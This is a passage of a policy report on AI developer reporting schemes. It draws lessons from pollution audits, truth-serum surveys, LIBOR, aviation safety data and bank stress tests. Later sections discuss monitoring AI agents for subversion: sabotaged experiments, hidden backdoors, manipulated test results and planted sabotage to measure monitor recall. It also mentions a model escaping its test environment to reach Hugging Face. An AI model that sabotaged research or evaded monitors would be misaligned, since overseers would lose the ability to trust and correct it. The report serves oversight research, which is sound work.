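Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust, but 59% of the colleges' readings exceeded it. Auditors had apparently chosen figures that were low enough to comply but not so low that they looked suspicious. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors still reported far more readings just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it) than the colleges found, so some were still misreporting.

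Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. These firms were about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system. The improvement therefore did not come merely from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Other evidence suggests that an auditor's source of income matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. The comparison was not a randomized experiment, so it is weaker evidence than the Gujarat results.

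### Whether honest audits reduced pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while air pollution showed no clear change.

A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the highest 1% of readings shrinks the average reduction to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping because these plants had a history of violations and their other samples were also far above average. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

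The reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to be punished if their pollution was reported honestly. When the regulator's own inspectors found readings up to one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70% of cases. More accurate reports on AI developers may similarly change little unless a regulator, customer or investor is likely to act on them.

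### Which changes mattered

Every plant under the new system received the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. The only partial exception is the accuracy pay, which began a year later. The pollution levels auditors reported fell during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy pay began. This suggests that the pay had its own effect, but something else may have changed at the same time.

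The four changes probably depended on one another. Auditors who received a higher fee could have continued to invent figures if nobody had repeated their readings. Even with the colleges repeating readings, a reputation for leniency would have remained valuable to auditors if plants had still chosen them. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely.

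An AI reporting scheme that copied only one of these changes, such as paying evaluators from a common fund, might therefore not produce a similar result. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that over a longer period the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors they were checking.

### Rewarding psychologists for admitting bad practice

Many things a company knows about itself, unlike a pollution reading, leave nothing for an auditor to check. In 2012, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tested whether Prelec's Bayesian truth serum could get people to admit things nobody could verify. They emailed 5,964 psychologists at American universities and received 2,155 anonymous responses about ten questionable research practices. Respondents also estimated how many of their colleagues had used each one.

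The researchers promised one group a donation to charity on their behalf. They told the other group that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful their answers were, as judged by the truth serum. This group received a link to Prelec's article but no details of the scoring.

| Practice | Admitted, ordinary donation | Admitted, truth serum |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting all of a study's outcome measures | 63.4% | 66.5% |
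| Excluding data after seeing how this affected the results | 38.2% | 43.4% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopping early because the desired result had appeared | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Only the increases for unexpected findings and early stopping met the study's strict threshold for statistical significance. The average admission rate, excluding falsification, rose from 33.0% to 36.6%. The serum tended to have a larger effect on practices that respondents found harder to defend, although this pattern was weaker without the question about falsifying data.

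The researchers both asked the serum group to be truthful and rewarded them for it, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two. Since respondents did not know how the scoring worked, they may have responded to the idea that an algorithm could detect lies. The researchers also had to assume that a higher admission rate was a more honest one, which is reasonable for misconduct because few people would falsely confess to it.

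### Later tests of the truth serum

Two later experiments were registered reports, for which a journal or review panel approves the design before the results are known. In *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, Schoenegger and Verheyen tried to repeat an earlier experiment in which the serum changed people's answers. They found no significant difference between respondents with the serum's incentive and those without it, but their sample was too small to rule out every effect that might matter in practice.

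Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, asked 877 people online whether they agreed with ten statements likely to attract disapproval, such as that some groups of people are inferior to others. They promised some participants a bonus if their truth-serum scores were in the top half. The bonus group's average agreement score was lower, at about 23 out of 50 compared with 25.0 (0.36 standard deviations), although it should have been higher if the serum made people more candid. Paying part of the bonus halfway through, to convince participants that the scheme was real, made no clear difference.

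One possible explanation is that participants expected the researchers to scrutinize their answers and gave answers they thought the researchers would like. Another is that the researchers misjudged which answers were embarrassing. In a fairly young sample, for example, agreeing that younger people are more productive at work may not be embarrassing. Neville and Williams could not compare the answers with the truth, so they could not tell which explanation was right.

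They do cite earlier large experiments in which the serum performed well. These used coin flips and dice rolls, so researchers knew how often each result should occur. The serum may therefore work better for simple facts, such as incident counts, than for matters that are partly opinion, such as how much AI has sped up research. These mixed results are reason enough for a reporting scheme not to rely on the serum as its main safeguard, and it would also be difficult to use with only four companies.

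### Asking how often instead of whether

The 2012 survey drew more criticism for its questions than for its incentive. Fiedler and Schwarz (2015), in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, pointed out that a careful researcher who runs dozens of extra analyses would have to admit to not reporting all measures, because no journal would print them all. Both groups answered the same ambiguous questions, so the ambiguity undermines the estimates of misconduct more than the comparison between the groups.

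Their more serious objection was that the survey used the share of people who had ever engaged in a practice as a measure of how common it was. If 60% of researchers have left out measures at least once, but each did so in only 10% of their studies, the practice affects 6% of studies. Fiedler and Schwarz asked 1,138 German psychologists clearer questions and also asked how often they had engaged in each practice. The resulting estimates were far lower.

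People also seem to be poor judges of how common a practice is among their peers. Fiedler and Schwarz asked 35 graduate students in the Netherlands to estimate the share of all hypothesis tests that each practice affected. Their estimates nearly matched the share of psychologists in the 2012 survey who had ever engaged in each practice, although the two figures should have been very different. This is a problem for the truth serum, which relies on predictions about other people, and a reason not to ask AI developers to estimate how often their rivals have incidents.

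Wording can also affect candor. In a smaller survey, the team that ran the 2012 study asked 133 people at a conference about 25 questionable practices. Those who could answer only yes or no admitted to an average of 3.8. Those who could choose between "never", "once or twice", "occasionally" and "frequently" admitted to 6.0, about 60% more. By comparison, the truth serum had raised the average admission rate by about a tenth, though with a different sample and different questions. Changing the answer options is also much cheaper than running a scoring scheme.

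An AI incident survey should therefore ask how many incidents a company found and how many test runs it searched. Anthropic's July review found three incidents in roughly 141,000 transcripts, or about one in 47,000. A company that found three in 1,000 would give the same answer if asked only whether it had found any.

The survey should also define an incident precisely. Psychologists who admitted to a practice in the 2012 survey usually considered what they had done defensible. Participants later gave the same practices much lower ratings when asked to judge them in general, whether or not they had engaged in them. A developer could likewise sincerely decide that its own near miss did not count.

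### From hundreds of plants to a few AI developers

The psychologists answered anonymously, and the only money at stake went to charity. A frontier developer could not be anonymous to an auditor, and an honest answer might stop it from launching a product. The survey is therefore better evidence of how a developer's employees might respond to questions than of how the company would.

The Gujarat experiment is the most relevant of these to companies, because its auditors had a financial reason to lie and the plants faced real penalties. But random checks work better when there are many audits. If each audit has a 20% chance of a repeat check, an auditor who fakes 15 of them has only about a 4% chance of escaping every check. An evaluator who fakes one report on an AI developer has an 80% chance of escaping. With so few developers, someone would need to check nearly every report to create a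 similar risk of getting caught.

Assigning evaluators at random would also be harder in AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and more volunteered than the new system could use. METR needed eleven weeks to examine one AI company, so changing evaluators every year would waste much of what each evaluator had learned. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to understand a client. They add that auditors in a concentrated market may have more reason to protect their reputations, but recent American experience suggests to them that this is not enough to keep reports reliable.

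An independent team could rerun a benchmark on a fixed version of a model, much as a second laboratory can measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same method. An estimate of AI's effect on research is harder to repeat. The second team would need the same internal data and might still honestly reach a different number, given how wide METR's margin of error was. Paying evaluators according to how closely they matched a second team would therefore penalize some honest disagreement, and might tempt both teams to report a safe, conventional figure.

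The large number of plants also made dishonesty easier to spot. So many readings fell just below the limit that they looked suspicious even before the colleges repeated any of them. Four AI developers are too few to produce such a pattern. Anthropic's statement that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2" put the company just below a round number, but a single figure like that could easily be true. An outsider would have to examine the company's evidence to find out.

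## Pooled private reports in banking, aviation and pay data

Companies in several industries already pool private information, often with more at stake than in the experiments. Four cases have records long enough to compare: an interest rate that banks estimated, aviation safety reports, a pay survey in Boston, and stress tests of American banks. None was a controlled experiment, so it is harder to tell which feature made a scheme work or fail.

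### LIBOR

The London Inter-Bank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was a set of daily interest rates meant to show what large banks paid to borrow from one another without collateral. Contracts worth at least $300 trillion referred to it, according to HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012). Each morning, panels of banks estimated their own borrowing costs in ten currencies for fifteen loan lengths. According to *The LIBOR Scandal* (2013), the panels ranged from 18 banks for the US dollar to six for the Danish krone. The dollar rate was the average of the ten estimates left after removing the four highest and four lowest.

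On many days a bank had not borrowed in a given currency for a given period, so it had to estimate the rate using its judgment. Nobody routinely compared these estimates with actual loans.

Banks had two reasons to misreport their figures. One was their own trading. If a bank in the middle ten raised its dollar figure by 0.05 percentage points and stayed in the middle ten, the published rate would rise by 0.005 points, and a trader due to receive three-month LIBOR on $10 billion would gain $125,000. A bank could also move the rate with a figure extreme enough to be discarded, because that figure pushed another bank's figure into the average.

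The other reason was fear of looking weak. The administrator published every bank's figure each day, and a high one suggested that lenders did not trust the bank. In a financial crisis, every bank on a panel had this reason to report a lower figure. Trimming protects against a few outliers, but it can't correct a bias that the whole panel shares.

The Financial Services Authority, then the British regulator, found that Barclays took its traders' requests into account when making its submissions, and that managers ordered lower figures to avoid bad press. Staff raised the issue with the compliance department three times, and the department failed to deal with it each time.

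Neither the formula nor LIBOR's oversight committee, on which the contributing banks were heavily represented, exposed any of this. Journalists questioned the figures in 2008, and the British regulator began investigating with regulators abroad in 2009. In June 2012 it fined Barclays £59.5 million, and US authorities fined the bank a further $360 million for misconduct that had begun as early as 2005.

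The Wheatley Review kept LIBOR, because replacing it quickly would have thrown too many contracts into doubt. Its main changes were:

- Submitting figures and administering the rate became regulated activities, and manipulation became a crime.
- A new administrator replaced the bankers' association.
- Banks had to support their estimates with records of transactions and submit to outside audits.
- The administrator stopped publishing rates for which there were too few transactions. This cost users little, since dollars, yen and sterling made up about 98% of the contracts HM Treasury examined.
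- Each bank's own figure stayed secret for three months, which gave banks less reason to worry about how it looked.

The review also considered other formulas. A median would have been less sensitive to outliers, but it would have let a single bank near the middle move the rate further. Picking one of the middle figures at random would have made manipulation unreliable, but also made the rate more volatile. A more radical idea was to make banks trade at the rates they quoted, so that a false quote would cost them money. But with 16 banks and $10 million per trade, one bank could have taken on $150 million of new exposure a day for each currency and loan length. The review judged a trading requirement unworkable in the short term.

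None of these reforms could bring back the underlying market. Banks had largely stopped making each other unsecured loans that lasted for months. In 2017 Andrew Bailey, then head of the British regulator, cited one rate for which the panel banks had made only 15 suitable transactions in all of 2016. He announced that the regulator would stop pressing banks to contribute after 2021. Most LIBOR rates ended that year, and the main dollar rates followed in 2023.

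SOFR, which replaced dollar LIBOR, is calculated from actual overnight loans, often worth more than a trillion dollars a day. It is much harder to manipulate, but because US government bonds secure the loans, it shows little about how risky lenders consider banks to be over three months, which LIBOR was supposed to reflect. Transaction data can still be manipulated. HM Treasury warned that in a thin market, a few trades at unusual prices would be enough to move the rate.

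### Aviation safety reports

In the 1970s the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) offered to waive penalties for people who promptly reported dangerous incidents. According to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, many aviators had misgivings about reporting to the agency that could punish them, so the FAA asked NASA to collect the reports instead. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976. It removes identifying details from each report, and the FAA may not ask who was involved.

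A pilot who has broken a rule can avoid the penalty by filing a report with ASRS within ten days. The pilot training site Boldmethod lists further conditions for this safe harbour for individuals: the violation must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the pilot must not have used the protection in the previous five years. ASRS receives about 100,000 reports a year, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*.

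Most of these reports are unverified. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's measurement. Some people file mainly to protect themselves, and many others never file. The agency therefore advises against using ASRS to measure trends, but considers it very effective for finding hazards.

The number of voluntary reports depends on how many incidents occur and what share of them people report. If incidents fall from 1,000 to 800 a year while the share reported rises from 10% to 15%, reports rise from 100 to 120 even though flying has become safer. The count is also a poor measure of accidents, which the penalty waiver does not cover.

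NASA also surveyed pilots directly and systematically. Wood (2009), in *Safety survey yields unreliable data*, reported that a review had found the results unfit for measuring safety rates or trends.

### Pooled flight data

Equipment on aircraft and on the ground records what happened whether or not anyone reports it. Since 2007, the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS) has combined airlines' private safety data with the FAA's. MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, holds the airlines' data in a form that does not identify them, which ASIAS says is meant to encourage participation. By 2019, ASIAS members included 47 airlines and 88 business aircraft operators, according to the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA, 2019).

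The pool has revealed dangers before they caused a crash. In 2014 a joint government-industry safety team adopted its first measures based entirely on ASIAS data, without a prior accident or incident. That year the FAA also used the data to warn airlines about takeoffs with the wing flaps in the wrong position.

But pooled reports are useful only if someone looks for the right pattern. On January 29, 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026) gave Congress the investigators' comparison of several records of earlier close calls near the airport.

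| Record | Period | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports of close calls with helicopters | 2020–2024 | 1.5 |
| Helicopters on two routes passing within 500 feet of an airplane | 2018–2025 | 5.6 |
| Automatic cockpit commands to avoid a collision | 2023–2025 | 15 |
| Helicopter and airplane within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 2021–2024 | 390 |

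Position data shows about four times as many close encounters as the pilots' reports by the 500-foot measure, and 260 times as many by the loosest one. How much pilots under-report therefore depends on what counts as a close encounter. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, recommended that the FAA create an objective definition and a public database of such encounters.

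Some of the position data existed before the crash, but nobody had used it to check the safety of the routes. NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the absence of effective data sharing and analysis among the contributing factors. According to the Washington Examiner, an NTSB investigator told the board that air traffic control managers had often discouraged reports because the reports made a facility look bad. The FAA had mostly reviewed incidents one at a time, to see whether anyone had broken a rule.

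### Pay in Boston

The Boston Women's Workforce Council, a partnership between the city and local employers, wanted to use payroll records to measure the pay gap between men and women, but few employers would hand them over. Boston University therefore built a system using secure multi-party computation, which adds up secret numbers without revealing them. Employers submit payroll data on their full-time staff, divided by type of job, and the council gets only the combined results, according to its *Ensuring Secure and Private Data Analysis*.

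In the first report, women earned 77 cents for every dollar men earned, according to Brown's *Tackling the Wage Gap with Code*. The survey then grew, according to figures in the Boston Women's Workforce Council's *Gender and Racial Wage Gaps in Boston by the Numbers*.

| Report | Employers | Employees | Total annual pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 69 | 112,600 | $11 billion |
| 2017 | 114 | 166,000 | $15 billion |
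| 2021 | 134 | 156,000 | $17.4 billion |

Pooling payrolls can reveal a gender pay gap that no single employer's figures show. Suppose one company employs 90 women and 10 men and pays everyone $40,000, while another employs 10 women and 90 men and pays everyone $100,000. Neither company has a pay gap, so averaging their gaps gives zero. But across both companies, women average $46,000 and men $94,000, so women earn 49 cents for every dollar men earn.

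The survey's weakness is that employers choose whether to take part. By 2019, 260 employers had signed the Boston Women's Workforce Council's pledge to examine their pay and report it anonymously (*2019 Report Highlights*, 2019), but the 2021 report covered only 134 employers, representing 14% of the area's workforce. Employers willing to sign such a pledge may pay women better than others do.

The trend is harder to interpret because the group of reporting employers changed. Between 2017 and 2021, average pay in the sample rose by 23%, from about $90,000 to $112,000, while the number of employees fell. Some of the increase was ordinary wage growth, but some may have come from a different mix of employers. Changes in the mix may also have contributed to the large fall in the pay gap reported in Boston University's *The Boston Women's Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (2023). Tracking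 only the employers that reported every time would give a cleaner comparison, but publishing their results next to the full total could reveal information about the others.

Nobody sees an employer's entries, so nobody can easily question them. This has probably done little harm, because an employer would gain almost nothing from a false entry. Its own pay gap stays secret, and the average employer in 2021 contributed less than 1% of the total. Employers also need accurate payroll records to pay their staff and taxes. Massachusetts has since adopted the technology for pay reports that state law requires, according to Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts*.

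### Bank stress tests

In early 2009 investors did not know which American banks could survive a deeper recession. The government stress-tested the 19 largest, which held about two-thirds of US bank assets. Each bank estimated its losses over the next two years under two scenarios. Supervisors questioned the estimates, asked for additional confidential data and then made their own projections. Every bank faced the same scenarios at the same time, so supervisors could use other banks' figures to challenge an estimate that looked too optimistic.

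On May 7 the government published the results for each bank. Ten banks needed a total of $75 billion in additional capital, less than the $100 billion to $200 billion analysts had expected.

Economists use event studies to judge whether investors learned anything new from such an announcement. They estimate how much a share would normally move given the market's movement that day, and subtract that from its actual movement. If a bank's shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market, and they rise 5% on a day when the market rises 1%, the abnormal return is 3.8%.

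Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, found that investors knew roughly which banks were weak before the results of the 2009 US stress test were published. In February, more than two months before the results, the head of the Federal Reserve indicated that the government would not use the test as a reason to nationalize banks. Shares in the banks that later turned out to need capital jumped, while the others hardly reacted. But investors did not know how much capital each weak bank needed. When the results came out, banks with larger shortfalls than expected had lower abnormal returns.

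That second finding depends on Peristiani and colleagues' use of each bank's share-price reaction in February as a stand-in for investors' expectations. Without it, the published shortfalls explain almost none of the variation in returns, but with it the model explains more than 60%. The stand-in is plausible because banks with a stronger reaction in February tended to have larger shortfalls, but the sample contained only 18 listed banks.

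Later tests also moved markets. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2015), in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, measured the size of each price movement regardless of its direction, because gains at some banks and losses at others can cancel out in an average. They found unusually large price changes and heavy trading around most announcements through 2015, especially for riskier banks. Shares in banks outside the test moved too, so investors also learned something about the industry from the results.

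Investors seem to have learned something about banks' default risk from the Federal Reserve's stress test results, rather than reacting only to what the regulator would do next. Until 2019 the Federal Reserve released the results in two stages, a week apart, and only the second could lead it to block dividends. Guerrieri and Modugno (2021), in *The Information Content of Stress Test Announcements*, found that good news in the first stage raised a bank's share price and lowered the cost of insuring its debt against default. When the Federal Reserve blocked payouts in the second stage, shares fell but the cost of insurance showed no clear response.

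A market reaction shows that investors found the results informative, but the results could still be wrong. A study cited by Guerrieri and Modugno gives more direct evidence of accuracy. It found that in European stress tests, each bank's estimated sensitivity to a downturn predicted its later losses fairly well.

Published results might also discourage investors from doing their own research. Flannery and colleagues found no decline in the number of analysts covering the tested banks or in the accuracy of their forecasts. But Heitz and Wheeler found that after disclosure began, bank shares moved more closely with the whole market, which suggests their prices carried less information about individual banks. Both findings could be true, since one study looked at analysts and the other at prices. Several researchers on the more favorable studies worked for the Federal Reserve, which runs the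 tests.

There is still disagreement about how much of the method to reveal. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve Board (2025) proposed publishing its models for comment, and in February 2026 it postponed new capital requirements until 2027 so that it could correct any deficiencies the comments revealed. Outsiders can find mistakes in a published model, but banks can also use it to find risky assets the model treats too leniently.

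### The four cases compared

Aviation takes up two rows because its voluntary reports and its pooled flight data work differently.

| Scheme | Who reported | What anyone checked | Who could gain from a false report | What the public saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBOR before reform | 6 to 18 banks per currency | Little; no routine comparison with loans | The bank and its traders | The rate and each bank's figure |
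| ASRS | Individual aviation staff | Very little | Someone excusing a violation | Anonymous accounts |
| ASIAS | Airlines and other operators | Recorded data alongside staff reports | An operator hiding a problem, though ASIAS does not name it | Warnings and selected findings |
| Boston pay survey | 69 to 134 employers | Little; individual entries stayed secret | Almost nobody | Pay gaps across employers |
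| Bank stress tests | 19 banks in 2009 | Supervisors redid each bank's projections | A bank short of capital | Results for each bank |

Banks reporting to LIBOR had a strong motive to lie and faced almost no checks, and LIBOR failed. Banks had an equally strong motive to lie in the stress tests, but supervisors could demand evidence. Checks on the Boston pay data were weak, but this mattered less because employers had little reason to lie. ASRS can tolerate inaccurate reports because it is meant to find hazards, and a single report can reveal one.

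Confidentiality encouraged pilots and employers to report. For LIBOR, delaying publication removed one reason for banks to distort their figures, but they could still gain on their trades by doing so, so audits were needed.

### Where AI developers fit

A survey of how much AI has sped up each developer's research would resemble LIBOR in that a few companies would estimate a quantity nobody observes directly, and investors and regulators would react to the answers. It would need audits from the start. Recorded quantities such as computing power would be easier to check but, like SOFR, would measure something a little different. A developer can double the computing power it uses for research without doubling its progress.

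Even a three-month delay in publishing company figures would protect AI developers' trade secrets better than it protected banks, because information about AI goes out of date faster. For the same reason, the figures would be less useful as a warning. At Anthropic's recent pace, a delayed figure could describe a model that the company had already surpassed twice.

Aviation is a better guide for incidents. AI developers, like airlines, all want to avoid an accident that would turn the public against the whole industry. They also keep logs of what their models do in tests, which could be used the way aviation uses position data. If every company searched its logs in the same way, the resulting incident count would be more informative than a count of what staff chose to report.

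But anonymity would be much harder to achieve than in aviation, where a pilot's report is one of 100,000 that ASRS receives each year. Removing OpenAI's name from a report that its model had escaped its test environment and reached Hugging Face would not have hidden the company's identity for long. The kinds of AI incidents also change as models improve, whereas a near collision between two aircraft means much the same thing from year to year.

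The Boston technique would work for AI developers, but they lack the conditions that made it safe. Pay in dollars has a settled meaning, while companies could count a task done by AI in several ways. A single developer would also make up a large share of the total and could gain a lot from a false entry. If developers agreed on a unit, they could follow the Boston example and pool the underlying totals, such as hours of work done by people and by AI, rather than each company's percentage.

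The 2009 bank stress tests are the most promising model for measuring capabilities, because they worked even though there were only 19 companies, which had a lot to lose. An examiner could give every AI developer the same tests on the same date, compare the answers and demand evidence from any company whose results looked odd. This would require legal access and a large staff. The bank tests involved more than 150 supervisors and other experts.

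Bank supervisors also had a standard measure, the ratio of capital to assets. The obvious remedy for a weak bank was to raise capital, which the government had promised to supply if investors would not. AI has no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is, and developers have no comparable way to correct a bad result. A yearly exam would also be too slow for AI. Exams would need to follow major training runs, and their tests would need replacing as they became too easy for newer models, which would make results harder to compare from year to year.

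## Company records and staff surveys as raw material

Between formal exams, a public signal could draw on information that AI developers already hold, such as computing bills, payrolls, activity logs and staff surveys. Chan and colleagues describe fourteen measures of AI R&D automation, the use of AI to carry out parts of AI research and development. They rate each measure on how feasible it would be to collect and how sensitive it would be to share.

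| Group | Measure | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Scores on AI research tasks | High | Low |
| | AI, people and mixed teams on the same tasks | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| | Share of planted sabotage attempts that oversight catches | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| | Tests for misaligned behavior | High | Low to moderate |
| | Fall in the computing power needed for a fixed score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
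| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
| | AI use in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| | Defects in AI-generated work | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| | Attempts by AI to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Organization | Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
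| | Distribution of computing power | Moderate to high | High |
| | Computing power as a share of R&D spending | High | Moderate |
| | What AI may do without human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Experiments are the easiest to compare across companies, because every company can run the same test. But a score on research tasks shows what AI could do rather than how much of a company's research it does. Comparing AI alone with teams of people and AI shows whether people still add anything, although skilled participants are expensive and vary between trials. A fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed score measures progress directly, but it does not show whether people, AI or better data caused it.

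The operational measures track daily work more directly. Software could classify what is on researchers' screens to show whether they are moving from writing code to checking AI's code, though staff may object to the surveillance. A company would track defects by checking random samples of AI-generated code and analysis and recording how closely anyone had reviewed each sample.

Headcount can be misleading because people may become more valuable as AI takes over the work around them, so a company could keep hiring researchers until shortly before it needed almost none. Permission lists are easy to compile, but they describe the rules rather than what happens in practice.

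Chan and colleagues suggest four of these for confidential reporting to governments: the distribution of computing power, its share of R&D spending, AI use in high-stakes decisions, and subversion incidents.

### Where the computing power goes

A company would report how much computing power it uses for each stage of training, for evaluation, for experiments, for running models internally and for serving customers. If internal use grows faster than customer use, AI is probably doing more of the research. If both double, the company may simply have grown.

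Companies already track computing power closely because it is expensive. They would also need to sort jobs into categories, which software could do from cluster records and agents' logs. The figures are highly sensitive because rivals could learn from them how much computing power a company has and how productively it uses it. In 2024, many developers stopped publishing even the amount of computing power used in their main training runs. Charnock and colleagues suggest a less revealing figure, the share of internal use that goes to models doing privileged work such as AI research, averaged over the month before publication.

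A company could manipulate the result through its labels, since an agent that tests a new training method might count as either evaluation or experimentation. The company could also reschedule jobs if it knew the sampling period in advance. A monthly average is harder to distort than a figure for a single week. Anthropic's published figures for safety computing cover one week in July 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

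Computing power can be added up across companies, but the result depends on the method. Suppose a large developer uses 20 of its 100 units of computing power internally and a small one uses 6 of its 10. The average of the two shares is 40%, while the pooled share is 26 out of 110, or 24%. The pooled share describes the industry's computing power better, but it barely reflects the small company's 60%. A technical improvement can also distort the trend in internal use. If agents come to need half as much computing power per task, internal use halves even though AI does as much research as before.

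### Computing power as a share of spending

The capital share of AI R&D is the cost of computing power for R&D divided by all R&D spending, including pay. A hypothetical developer that spends $6 billion on computing power for R&D and $2 billion on staff and other R&D costs has a capital share of 75%. The share should rise as AI takes over work from people, but it also changes for other reasons.

| What changes | Computing power | Everything else | Capital share |
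|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $6 billion | $2 billion | 75% |
| AI takes over $1 billion of staff work at a cost of $0.5 billion | $6.5 billion | $1 billion | 87% |
| The company adds a $4 billion training run | $10 billion | $2 billion | 83% |
| AI takes over the same work and computing prices halve | $3.25 billion | $1 billion | 76% |

The extra training run looks much like automation, and the fall in prices almost hides real automation. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) includes a narrower ratio, which compares what a company spends on running models for AI research with what it pays its researchers. The extra training run would not affect this ratio, but price changes still would.

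This is the cheapest of the four measures to collect and the least sensitive. Companies already record the costs for budgets and taxes, and the share reveals little about their techniques. They could still skew the share by choosing how quickly to write off their own chips or whether to count stock given to staff as pay. Fixed accounting rules would limit this. The dollar amounts are also easy to combine across companies, though the biggest spender would dominate the total.

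### AI in major decisions

Decisions such as launching a large training run, dividing computing power among teams or deploying a model matter far more than most research tasks. After each one, the people involved would fill in a short questionnaire on whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or raised a risk that changed the outcome. They would also report whether they adopted the AI's recommendation without significant changes and how they oversaw the AI.

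The questionnaire takes little effort once it is part of the sign-off process, but someone must first define what counts as a major decision. Suppose staff adopt AI's recommendations unchanged in 2 of 10 large decisions and 72 of 90 small ones. The company can report 20% if it counts only the large decisions and 74% if it counts them all. Staff may also play down AI's role to protect their reputations, and an outsider would find this hard to detect because a person signs the form either way.

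Staff survey answers could expose a company's strategy, so it has good reason to keep them private. Averaging would protect them, but a government could learn almost nothing from an average importance rating of 3.2 out of 5. Reporting a count would be clearer, for example that staff at two of four companies had launched a major training run on AI's recommendation without significantly changing it. Neither figure would show whether the decisions were good, so Chan and colleagues suggest reading this measure alongside the defect rate.

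### Attempts to subvert research

A subversion incident is an attempt by an AI system to undermine real research, for instance by sabotaging an experiment, hiding a backdoor in code or manipulating test results. The company would record how it noticed the attempt, how much damage the attempt did or could have done, and whether the system seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. Finding such attempts takes costly monitoring, and publishing reports of them can damage confidence in the company's products and reveal weak points.

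The number of incidents a company reports depends heavily on how it defines them. In August 2026, Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions, and according to Mint an automatic monitor blocked about 0.002% of them, or roughly 20,000. A second monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to people, or about 220 that month. Neither figure is a count of subversion, but a company that reported every blocked action would seem to have about 90 times as many problems as one that reported only the cases sent to people.

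A company can also lower its count by monitoring less or by attributing doubtful cases to misunderstanding. If three companies with weak monitors find five incidents each and a fourth with a good monitor finds 200, the industry total of 215 mostly reflects the quality of that one monitor.

Planted sabotage could help correct for attempts that monitors miss. The company instructs a model to misbehave in a copy of its research environment and counts how often its monitors notice. If they catch 80% of planted attempts and detect 32 real ones, the company can estimate that there were about 40 real attempts. The correction is rough, because a model that misbehaves unprompted may be subtler than one following instructions.

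A single successful attempt to corrupt the next model's training would matter more than a hundred clumsy ones. Aggregate figures should therefore include the number of incidents at each severity level, not just the total.

### Disclosures about internal models

Charnock and colleagues ask about the models themselves. Their fifteen questions include how internal models relate to those on sale, whether they run without human steering for seconds or for days, which uses the company prohibits and roughly how many employees have access. They suggest starting with four disclosures that would be useful without burdening companies much:

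- which worrying behaviors the company monitors and how it plans to respond
- how the capabilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones
- which safeguards apply to internal models
- what share of changes to its training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how

This shortlist omits the share of computing power used internally, because Charnock and colleagues fear that disclosing it could prompt rivals to speed up. Only the last item requires a number, which needs context. If a company goes from reviewing 90% of 1,000 changes to 95% of 10,000, its review rate improves, but the number of unreviewed changes rises from 100 to 500.

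Delaney and colleagues wrote their guide for the internal-use reports that new rules in California, New York and the EU call for. They organize the evidence by whether an AI system or a malicious employee has the means, motive and opportunity to do harm. For means, they propose that a company report the share of software tasks in its own code that its model can solve. The company would also compare the computing power spent on experiments that AI designed and coded with the amount spent on people's experiments. Evidence of motive includes tests that give a model what looks like an unmonitored chance to misbehave, and evidence of opportunity includes the model's permissions.

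The public would get a summary of the evidence about AI systems. Details of defences against malicious employees would go to regulators in a confidential annex. Delaney and colleagues would also have companies explain why they left out any of the listed evidence, which would make omissions easier to interpret.

Both groups want reports about every three months, and sooner after important changes. Delaney and colleagues want one within 14 days if a new model undermines the company's previous argument that its internal use is safe. Anthropic made an early version of its Claude Mythos Preview model available internally on February 24, 2026 and announced the model on April 7. Under the 14-day rule, regulators would have had a report four weeks before the announcement, while a quarterly report could have arrived after it.

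### Programmers who felt faster but were slower

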